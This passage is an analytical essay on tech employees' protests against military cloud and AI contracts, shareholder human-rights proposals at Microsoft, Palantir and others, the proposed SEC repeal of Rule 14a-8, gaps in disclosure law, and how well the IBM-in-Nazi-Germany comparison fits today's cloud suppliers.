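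Her employment contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. She spoke anyway, and her example led colleagues to look for the same clause in their own contracts. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it. One told The Washington Post that the clause served to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

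In the first week of November, a Google executive told the British staff that the company would not use the clause against former employees. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google had also dropped the lifetime ban from new contracts but left the old ones unchanged. Staff want Google to amend those too, because a company can withdraw an assurance more easily than it can change a signed contract.

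British law already cancels any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Broadly, this means passing on information, in the public interest, that the worker reasonably believes shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to safety. Disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions than those to a regulator. Liguori's criticism might well have fallen outside the protection because it was largely moral and concerned contracts that journalists had already reported. Google's reversal therefore helps people like her.

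She worked on electricity, so she added little to what outsiders know about Israel's use of Google's services, but she could describe first-hand how Google handled staff objections. The engineers who know most about the military work still have jobs and often security clearances, and Google's reversal doesn't release them from secrecy.

Like Liguori, about 600 employees opposed the Pentagon deal. They signed a letter against it, and more than 20 directors and vice presidents did so openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. The signatories argued that Google could be sure of avoiding harm only by refusing classified work altogether. Their argument is strengthened by how little a supplier can see on a classified network.

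Google went ahead, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that workers have lost much of the influence they had in 2018, when they protested against Project Maven. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, recounts that he also campaigned from the inside and left when he failed. In May, DeepMind staff in Britain began seeking recognition for a union that could be the first at a leading AI laboratory, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). Google replied that no formal vote had taken place, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*.

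### Workers who lost their jobs

In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after workers staged sit-ins against Nimbus in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity. Some denied it, and a group of them complained to the US labour board.

In August 2025, after the reports about Unit 8200, current and former Microsoft workers set up a camp at its headquarters near Seattle, paddled kayaks up to executives' waterfront homes and held a sit-in in the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed four employees over the protests, citing serious breaches of company policy. In KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026), Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft engineer and one of the organisers, said that Microsoft's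 decision to cut services a month after the protests proved that direct action works. The protests may have helped, but Microsoft acted on evidence from its second review, which it had announced on 15 August, before the sit-in.

Microsoft's treatment of quieter dissent is more worrying than its response to the occupation of an executive's office, which few employers would overlook. Investor Advocates for Social Justice cites a Bloomberg report that the company asked the FBI to help track protests, flagged internal emails containing words such as "Gaza" and deleted some posts about the protests. If employees think mentioning Gaza will draw attention from security staff, the company will hear about fewer abuses.

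### What shareholders asked for

Investors in an American company can put a request to a vote at its annual meeting. These votes are usually advisory, so the board may ignore even a majority, but boards dislike losing them and large investors notice the results.

Shareholders' main request to Microsoft is for a report on how well its due diligence prevents, identifies and addresses customers' use of its cloud and AI products to violate human rights or the laws of war. In 2025 the request came from 59 shareholders with more than $80 million in stock, according to their briefing, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*. They held roughly 0.002% of the company, but their proposal won 26.34% of the vote that December, according to the *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation* by PRI, an investor network. PRI also lists an earlier proposal for an independent report on government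 customers, including the military, which won 20.43%. Filers with more than $300 million in shares resubmitted the 2025 proposal for the meeting on 8 December 2026.

The National (2025) reported that Microsoft's board opposed the 2025 proposal, arguing that the company's due diligence already followed the UN Guiding Principles and that third parties had evaluated it. But the existing checks had missed Unit 8200's call archive, which weakens the board's argument.

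Outside the company, ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, also opposed the proposal, saying the sponsors had designed it to target Israel. The affiliated investor group JLens made the same argument to the SEC, the US markets regulator. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended voting against the proposal. The supporting material did concentrate on Israel, but the request itself covers every customer, and the 2026 filing also cites a Chinese surveillance firm and US immigration enforcement.

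On 5 November 2025, a month before the vote, Microsoft used its *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025) to announce its Trusted Technology Review channel for staff concerns and some stronger due diligence steps. It sent this filing to the shareholders it was asking to reject the proposal, so the proposal probably influenced the announcement even though it did not pass.

Palantir's Class F stock gives its founders Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel 49.999999% of the votes between them, so a shareholder proposal they oppose has almost no chance of a majority. On 3 June 2026 a Catholic congregation, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, asked Palantir to publish an assessment of its products' effects on human rights. About 12.5% of votes were in favour, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*. The filers put support among non-insiders at 56%.

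Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026) explains the difference. It excluded all class F shares and other insider-owned shares, assuming that the insiders had followed the board and voted against. The two percentages imply that outside investors cast only about 22% of the votes, so the proposal would have lost even if all of them had backed it. The assumption is reasonable, but the 56% covers only the outsiders who voted. It also doesn't measure opinion on military work in particular, because the sisters' case dealt largely with immigration enforcement, policing and health data. Norway's sovereign wealth fund manager and several large American public pension funds supported the sisters.

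A separate Palantir proposal did focus on the military, asking for an independent report on how the company decides whether customers' use of its defence products contributes to violations in conflict zones. The board opposed both proposals. Boardroom Alpha's *Palantir Technologies Inc (PLTR) 2026 Annual Meeting* summarises its reasons: many of the allegations were inaccurate, customers own their data, Palantir already has a privacy and civil liberties team, and secrecy obligations would prevent an assessor from examining the most sensitive contracts.

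The last reason is true, but it doesn't justify refusing any assessment. Palantir could still publish which features warn officers about old records, what training it gives and when it has turned a customer down. If the allegations are inaccurate, an independent assessment would also show that convincingly. The sisters filed the proposal again in October.

Amazon's investors have voted on whether the company should commission an independent report on how it vets customers for its surveillance, image recognition and cloud storage products. In 2022, before the Gaza war, about 40% of votes were in favour. The board answered that the company's policies already prohibited abuse. That answer looks weaker now that AWS has said it cannot see its customers' work.

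Like Palantir, Google's parent company, Alphabet, is controlled by its founders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes. In 2025, Alphabet's board opposed an outside audit, relying on Google's weakened AI principles.

### The plan to repeal the proposal rule

These votes depend on Rule 14a-8, a federal rule from 1942. It requires a company to include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its voting papers, which go to every investor at the company's expense. On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule. Without it, state law and each company's bylaws would determine whether investors could raise a proposal.

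SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) explains that the commission thinks the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave it, forces it to make judgments about state law that others should make, and has held back the development of state rules. The commission also estimates savings of about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, which implies about 800 proposals a year. The savings are small for companies of this size.

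A second change could matter almost as much. Most investors vote in advance by authorising the company's managers to cast their votes. Under the change, managers could use those votes against a shareholder proposal that was raised at the meeting but wasn't in the company's papers, unless the investor had ticked a box to stop them. In *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points for investors lobbying Congress, McRitchie (2026) objects that leaving the box blank would count as consent. The objection is fair, since few people read voting papers closely. McRitchie's financial evidence in favour of shareholder proposals is less relevant here because it comes from votes on corporate governance, not human rights.

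On 14 August 2026, SEC staff had already stopped responding to companies that wanted their informal agreement before leaving a proposal out (Keel, May and Pustulka 2026, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*). A company can now leave a proposal out and wait to see whether the filers sue. Public comment on the proposed repeal closed on 20 November, and a final decision could come before the 2027 round of meetings. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 whatever the SEC does (Holloway 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). A repeal would hurt the filers at Palantir more than those at Microsoft, unless Palantir made a similar commitment.

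### Whether any law compels disclosure

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a cloud company to publish a list of its military customers and what they do with its services, though a few laws require partial disclosure.

The Pentagon announces unclassified contracts worth $7.5 million or more, naming the supplier and giving the price and a sentence or two about the work. American securities law requires companies to tell investors what is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor's decision. Contracts like Nimbus can fall outside this requirement, even if they are disastrous for the people they affect, because they are small relative to the company's revenue. Google's half of Nimbus, spread over the contract's first seven years, comes to about $86 million a year, or roughly a four-thousandth of Alphabet's revenue in 2024.

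Congress can require more disclosure. Since 2012, companies with shares on US exchanges have had to report certain dealings with Iran to the SEC, however small. A similar rule for sales to armed forces accused of grave abuses would be simple to write, but Congress would have to name those forces, and some belong to US allies.

The EU has gone further on due diligence. Its 2024 directive requires large companies to identify, prevent and remedy human rights harm. Amendments in 2026 narrowed it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. They also removed the EU-wide rules on victims' claims for compensation, capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover and delayed compliance until July 2029. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are easily large enough to be covered. Palantir probably isn't,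 because most of its revenue comes from the United States.

The directive covers a company's suppliers much more fully than its customers. It applies to the company's own operations, its subsidiaries, and business partners that provide it with goods and services. On the sales side, it covers only partners that distribute, transport or store the company's products on its behalf, which an army renting servers does not do. It also excludes the distribution of weapons and dual-use goods under export control once a government has authorised the export.

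The gap already existed in the 2024 version, before the amendments. A lawyer might argue that running a data centre near Amsterdam is part of Microsoft's own operations, so storing unlawfully recorded calls there is a harm the company must address itself. The argument is plausible, but no court can test it under the directive before 2029.

Other European laws have similar gaps. France's 2017 corporate vigilance law covers subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, but not customers. The EU's AI Act exempts systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security use. EU sustainability reporting rules can require a large company to describe serious human rights harm connected with its products, but the company judges what is serious enough to report and may leave out classified information.

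## How well the IBM comparison fits today's cloud companies

Critics of military cloud contracts often compare the suppliers to IBM in Nazi Germany. The comparison is popular because nobody defends the Nazi regime and because IBM, like cloud companies, sold data processing. But what IBM did differs from the popular account, and today's suppliers differ from each other at least as much as they differ from IBM.

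### Who draws the comparison

Technology workers were comparing their industry to IBM well before the Gaza war. In December 2016, amid fears that the incoming US administration would create a register of Muslims, employees of companies including Google, Twitter and IBM itself pledged never to build a database based on religious belief. MeriTalk's *Tech Employees Sign Pledge Against Creating Muslim Database* quotes their statement that IBM had "collaborated to digitize and streamline the Holocaust". In June 2018 Amazon employees asked chief executive Jeff Bezos to stop selling facial recognition to police and to stop hosting Palantir because of its work for US immigration enforcement. According to Gizmodo, they wrote that "we understand how IBM's systems were employed in the 1940s to help Hitler".

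Since the war began, writers have applied the comparison to Israel's suppliers. CounterPunch's *Big Tech and the Architecture of the Israeli Genocide Against Palestinians* (2025) links IBM's work for the Nazis with South Africa's pass laws and with Silicon Valley today. Do Not Panic's *How Microsoft Became A Hub For Israeli Intelligence* claims that Israel's crimes "would not be possible without Microsoft", just as Nazi crimes could not have happened without IBM.

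Edwin Black, who made IBM's role famous, wrote in a 2021 article for the Jewish News Syndicate (JNS) that without the company "there would still have been a Holocaust", though a slower and less industrial one. He also compared IBM with modern technology companies, asking what "a Hitler-type regime" could do with today's equipment, but he mentioned China and California, not Israel. He would probably dislike seeing his book used against Israel's suppliers. He founded the movement Stop Genocide Against Israel, according to JNS's *Edwin Black*, and has accused Amnesty International of timing a press release for "anti-Israel impact".

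IBM is also among the companies accused today. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft admonished for role in facilitating Gaza genocide* reports that Francesca Albanese, the UN Special Rapporteur, named IBM, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Palantir as companies that would have divested "long ago" if they had done proper due diligence.

Some historians and reviewers reject the comparison because they think Black exaggerated what IBM did. Other critics object to comparing anything, and Israel in particular, with the Nazis. Critics seldom base their objections on a defense of cloud companies.

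### The argument in steps

Supporters of the comparison rarely spell out their reasoning. Set out in full, it goes like this:

1. IBM supplied the means by which the Nazis identified their victims.
2. IBM knew, or should have known, what they were doing with its machines.
3. IBM kept leasing and servicing the machines anyway.
4. A company that does these things shares the blame for its customer's crimes.
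5. Today's cloud companies do the same things for customers who commit grave crimes.
6. Therefore, today's cloud companies share the blame for those crimes.

The popular claim that IBM's machines picked out the Jews is the weakest part of the history, since most historians think the Nazis identified victims through paper records and informers. Black still wrote in 2021 of repairmen servicing machines at Auschwitz, although the memorial there says the camp had none. The argument against IBM doesn't depend on the machines having identified victims, because the SS used them to allocate slave labour, and that was substantial help with a crime.

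The same premise may be truer of some modern suppliers. A census card from 1933 had no name on it, but a recorded phone call belongs to a particular person, and an analyst can search for it. Officers of Unit 8200 reportedly did so to prepare air strikes. There is less evidence that civilian firms helped develop the systems that rank people as targets. According to Truthout's *US Tech Giants Are Storing Data for Israeli Military*, +972 Magazine and Local Call could not confirm that any had helped develop Lavender, the Israeli army's scoring program.

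"Knew, or should have known" combines two separate legal tests. Nobody has proved that Thomas Watson, IBM's president, knew of the extermination, and showing that he should have known is not enough to call him an accomplice to murder.

The premise about continuing service is the best supported, and the comparison is most useful here. IBM's repairmen visited customers twice a month, and Black wrote that without new cards the machines would have been "like rifles without bullets". A cloud company has even more control because the service runs on its own machines. It can end a subscription in an afternoon, while IBM would have had to withhold repairs and wait for its customers' stock of cards to run out.

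### Seven cases side by side

Whether today's firms "do the same" depends on the firm. Many of the entries for IBM in South Africa, Cisco and Microsoft are allegations that have never gone to trial.

| Case | Tailored to the customer's purpose? | Continuing service? | Substitutes? | What did the supplier know? | Could it withdraw? | Are the crimes established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM in Germany | Yes: made-to-order cards | Yes: leases, repairs, cards | Few | Persecution; knowledge of the genocide unproven | Yes in the 1930s; doubtful after 1941 | Yes |
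| Zyklon B | Product no; training yes | Yes: repeated orders | None in the region | The killings, the court found | Yes | Yes |
| IBM in South Africa | Allegedly, for one Bantustan | Allegedly, training and repairs | Some: IBM lost a bid | That its machines held race records | Yes | Yes |
| Cisco in China | Allegedly, to find Falun Gong members | Allegedly, updates and training | Some: China invited several firms to bid | Allegedly, the aims of the persecution | Yes | Widely documented, not tried |
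| Nimbus | Terms yes; services not known to be | Yes, for up to 23 years | Yes | Written warnings of possible abuse | Only by breaking the contract | Partly; genocide disputed |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Reportedly, a separate area | Yes, with engineers | Yes: Amazon, reportedly | Disputed before August 2025, specific after | Yes, and it did in part | Partly; genocide disputed |
| Maven | Yes: built for targeting | Yes | For the language models, yes | That it was for choosing targets | Varies by company | Disputed |

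What Cisco is accused of comes closest to what people imagine IBM did. Justice Sotomayor's Supreme Court dissent recounts allegations that Cisco's internal files called Falun Gong members "viruses" and "despicable", and that Cisco later added video surveillance and facial recognition, which became a primary means of identifying practitioners at protests. Sherman reports that Cisco presentations described Falun Gong material as a "threat". If the allegations are true, Cisco built a system to pick members of a persecuted group out of a population, which IBM's machines in Germany probably did not do.

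Microsoft's case looks more like that of IBM in the historical record, where a local branch was close to the customer and the head office knew less. According to IHRB, Microsoft engineers in Israel, some of whom had served in Unit 8200, worked directly with the unit to adapt Azure to its requirements. In *Meet the fired Microsoft employees challenging the company’s complicity* (Arria, 2025), dismissed workers say that support requests from the Israeli military reach engineers abroad under false names, and that Microsoft places staff in military units to work on classified surveillance systems. These are accusations by campaigners, but if both are true, some of the company's engineers knew exactly whom they were helping while others had no chance to find out.

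Several of today's suppliers have a weaker excuse for staying than IBM had. IBM's New York headquarters lost control of its subsidiary during the war, whereas Google and Amazon still have control and agreed not to suspend their service. Microsoft was able to leave and has partly withdrawn.

The largest difference, shown in the last column, is how firmly the abuses have been established. Courts and historians settled long ago that the Nazis committed genocide. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) states that the organisation has found crimes against humanity and acts of genocide by Israeli authorities, but Israel denies this and the International Court of Justice has not ruled on genocide. On Iran, Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cisco's Real Stakes* (2026) reports that more than 100 international lawyers have declared that the first weeks of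 the US campaign showed apparent violations of the Geneva Conventions, though this is expert opinion rather than a court verdict.

A fair comparison asks what a careful executive could have known at the time. It would be unfair to set what we now know about the Nazis against what courts have so far decided about Israel, because no court had ruled on Nazi crimes when IBM was making its decisions. In late 1938, IBM's Thomas Watson had newspaper accounts of a pogrom. In late 2025, Microsoft's managers had an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and a press report naming the unit and the system involved. Judging by the available documents, Microsoft had the clearer warning, though the Nazi regime made no secret of its hatred.

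### "The product is general-purpose"

Cisco's lawyer made this argument about its switches and routers, and cloud companies can make a similar one about storage. The defence is sound up to a point, because a supplier cannot foresee every use of a product that thousands of businesses buy, and a rule that held it responsible for all of them would make it risky to sell a state anything. A former State Department legal adviser, writing for the Transnational Litigation Blog in support of the people suing Cisco, conceded that selling only off-the-shelf equipment would probably not amount to aiding and abetting. But he wrote that Cisco allegedly "crossed the line from passive supplier to knowing abettor" by designing a system for a purpose it understood.

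The IBM case shows why the general-purpose defence needs limits. Punched-card machines, which railways and insurance companies used for decades, were as general-purpose as any cloud service. If a product's ordinary uses excused anything its supplier did afterwards, they would excuse maintaining the machines the SS used to allocate prisoners.

The best reply is to look at what this customer received. A cloud contract usually includes engineers' time, configuration and advice as well as standard software. IHRB's *Tech companies must face up to accusations of complicity in conflict* adds that the purpose of a platform like Azure is to find patterns in masses of data quickly, and that an army can use those patterns to choose people or buildings to attack. Not every database is a weapon, but "only data management" is a poor description of what an intelligence unit is buying.

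The reply is strong against Microsoft if the company built a separate area for Unit 8200. It is weaker against Google and Amazon, since nothing published shows that they adapted a Nimbus service for a military unit. Palantir can hardly use the defence for Maven. Anthropic could try it, since Claude is a general-purpose model, but the company supplied Claude to classified military networks and knew that the military would use it for intelligence analysis and planning.

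### "Somebody else would have supplied it"

In August 2025 Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its archive from Microsoft to Amazon, though nobody has confirmed that the data got there. EFF notes that +972 Magazine and Local Call had found a year earlier that the Israeli military was already storing intelligence on Amazon's cloud. The military therefore had a substitute for Microsoft that it already knew well.

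This defence works better for cloud companies than it would have for IBM. According to an Oregon State University blog's summary of Black's book, IBM had an effective monopoly on the technology and was the only maker of the cards. The Nazis looked for alternatives, but they could not have changed supplier in a few weeks.

The defence that someone else would have been the supplier has a poor record in court, and it did not save Bruno Tesch, who sold poison gas to Auschwitz. It also excuses too much, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google could each point to the others, and none would be responsible for a service that one of them was providing.

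The defence is stronger as a claim about consequences, because a withdrawal that changes nothing for the victims achieves little. But even a customer that finds a new supplier can lose time. Suppose a unit relies on searches of its archive to make ten unlawful arrests a week, and rebuilding the archive elsewhere takes six weeks. A supplier that cuts off access at once prevents about 60 arrests. If it keeps the service running until the customer has copied everything and the new system works, it prevents none. So it matters whether Microsoft helped to move the recordings out of Europe, as Access Now and other groups allege.

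The best reply is that a company that takes over an archive another supplier has dropped, after worldwide press coverage of its contents, cannot claim it didn't know what the archive held. If Amazon accepted Unit 8200's recordings after August 2025, it had far better notice than Microsoft had in 2021. Each refusal therefore makes it harder for the next company to plead ignorance, though it does not stop a company that is willing to take the risk. In this case that company would be Amazon, which had also promised Israel not to suspend its service.

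### "A company should not overrule an elected government at war"

Voters can remove a government but not a supplier's chief executive. Governments also have intelligence that their suppliers never see, and a country is in a weak position if its armed forces depend on a foreign company's approval. The Pentagon argued along these lines against Anthropic, and defenders of the Nimbus terms make the same case for Israel. These are strong reasons not to let a supplier approve or veto individual operations, which no supplier is competent to do.

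This argument is much weaker as a reason to sell. A company that declines a contract has not overruled the government, which can still build the system itself or buy it elsewhere. Companies make such choices regularly. Microsoft's fired workers pointed out to Arria that the company ended sales to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and once gave up its investment in an Israeli surveillance start-up. Russia is an easier case, because Western governments wanted companies to leave, but it shows that suppliers are willing to judge some governments at war.

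Elections are also a weaker defence than they are made out to be, because the people at risk usually cannot vote in them. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote for the Israeli government that watches them, and the children killed in Minab had no say in American policy. The authority an election gives a government over its own citizens does not imply the consent of people in another territory.

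IBM's history is also a warning against deferring to one's own government. After the pogrom of 1938, the US secretary of state advised Watson not to break with Germany. If deferring to its government were enough to excuse a supplier, that advice would excuse IBM.

The law that governments accept is a better test than elections. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, by November 2024, 57 countries, led by the United States, had endorsed a declaration that military use of AI must comply with international law. A supplier that makes compliance a condition of sale to one of these countries is asking it to do what it has already agreed to do.

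Deference also leaves the victims with nobody to turn to. In the Cisco case, the Supreme Court's majority suggested that "the political branches or other international actors may well provide redress". David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, treats this as speculation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*. Before the ruling, *Cisco's Real Stakes* had warned that if the Court closed the door, "the only protection left will be corporate self-policing". A company that defers to its government gives up that protection too, and many companies seem to have done so already. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* (2026), written with the Dutch peace organisation PAX, concludes that technology firms have abandoned their own red lines while AI is speeding up targeting beyond meaningful human control.

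### Whether the comparison trivialises the Holocaust

The Nazis set out to kill every Jew they could reach, and murdered about six million. Many people think it cheapens those deaths to mention them in a dispute about data storage. The offence is greater when the customer accused of abuses is Israel, where many survivors rebuilt their lives. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body, includes comparisons of current Israeli policy with that of the Nazis among its possible examples of antisemitism. In 2019 the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum rejected analogies between the Holocaust and any other event. Hundreds of scholars asked it to retract the statement, arguing that such a rule would make it almost impossible to learn from the past.

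The usual answer is that the comparison concerns the supplier's conduct, not the scale of the crime. Courts often reason this way. In the Furundžija case, which concerned the rape of a single prisoner in Bosnia, the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges relied on the Zyklon B trial to decide what a helper must know to be guilty, without equating the crime with Auschwitz. Someone can likewise ask what IBM should have done when it learned of the persecution, and ask the same question about Microsoft, without comparing Gaza to the Holocaust.

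That answer works only for people who keep to it, and many don't. Alvarez's *Microsoft is an active partner in the genocide* reports that one speaker at the August 2025 protest on Microsoft's campus called the war "the holocaust of our lifetime". Another, Hossam Nasr, said that hosting the surveillance data was "not a neutral act". Nasr's remark can be checked against invoices and contracts. The other speaker compared the crimes themselves, so the objection applies fully to that speech.

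The scale of an abuse has some bearing on a supplier's conduct. Under the UN Guiding Principles, the worse the abuse, the less time a company may wait for its customer to change. The size of a crime can also affect whether a supplier could plausibly have missed it.

The Microsoft workers' campaign usually relies on a different precedent. No Azure for Apartheid's petition *Microsoft* cites the company's divestment from South Africa in April 1986, as did the workers who spoke to Arria. South Africa fits the facts better in some ways. IBM allegedly worked there on identity records that controlled where people could live and travel, a function close to that of the Israeli permit app on Microsoft's servers. The South African state also had many lawful functions, as Israel does and the SS did not. Israel rejects the charge of apartheid too, but the International Court of Justice has found its restrictions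 on Palestinian movement discriminatory, so campaigners who use this precedent can start from a court's finding about the customer.
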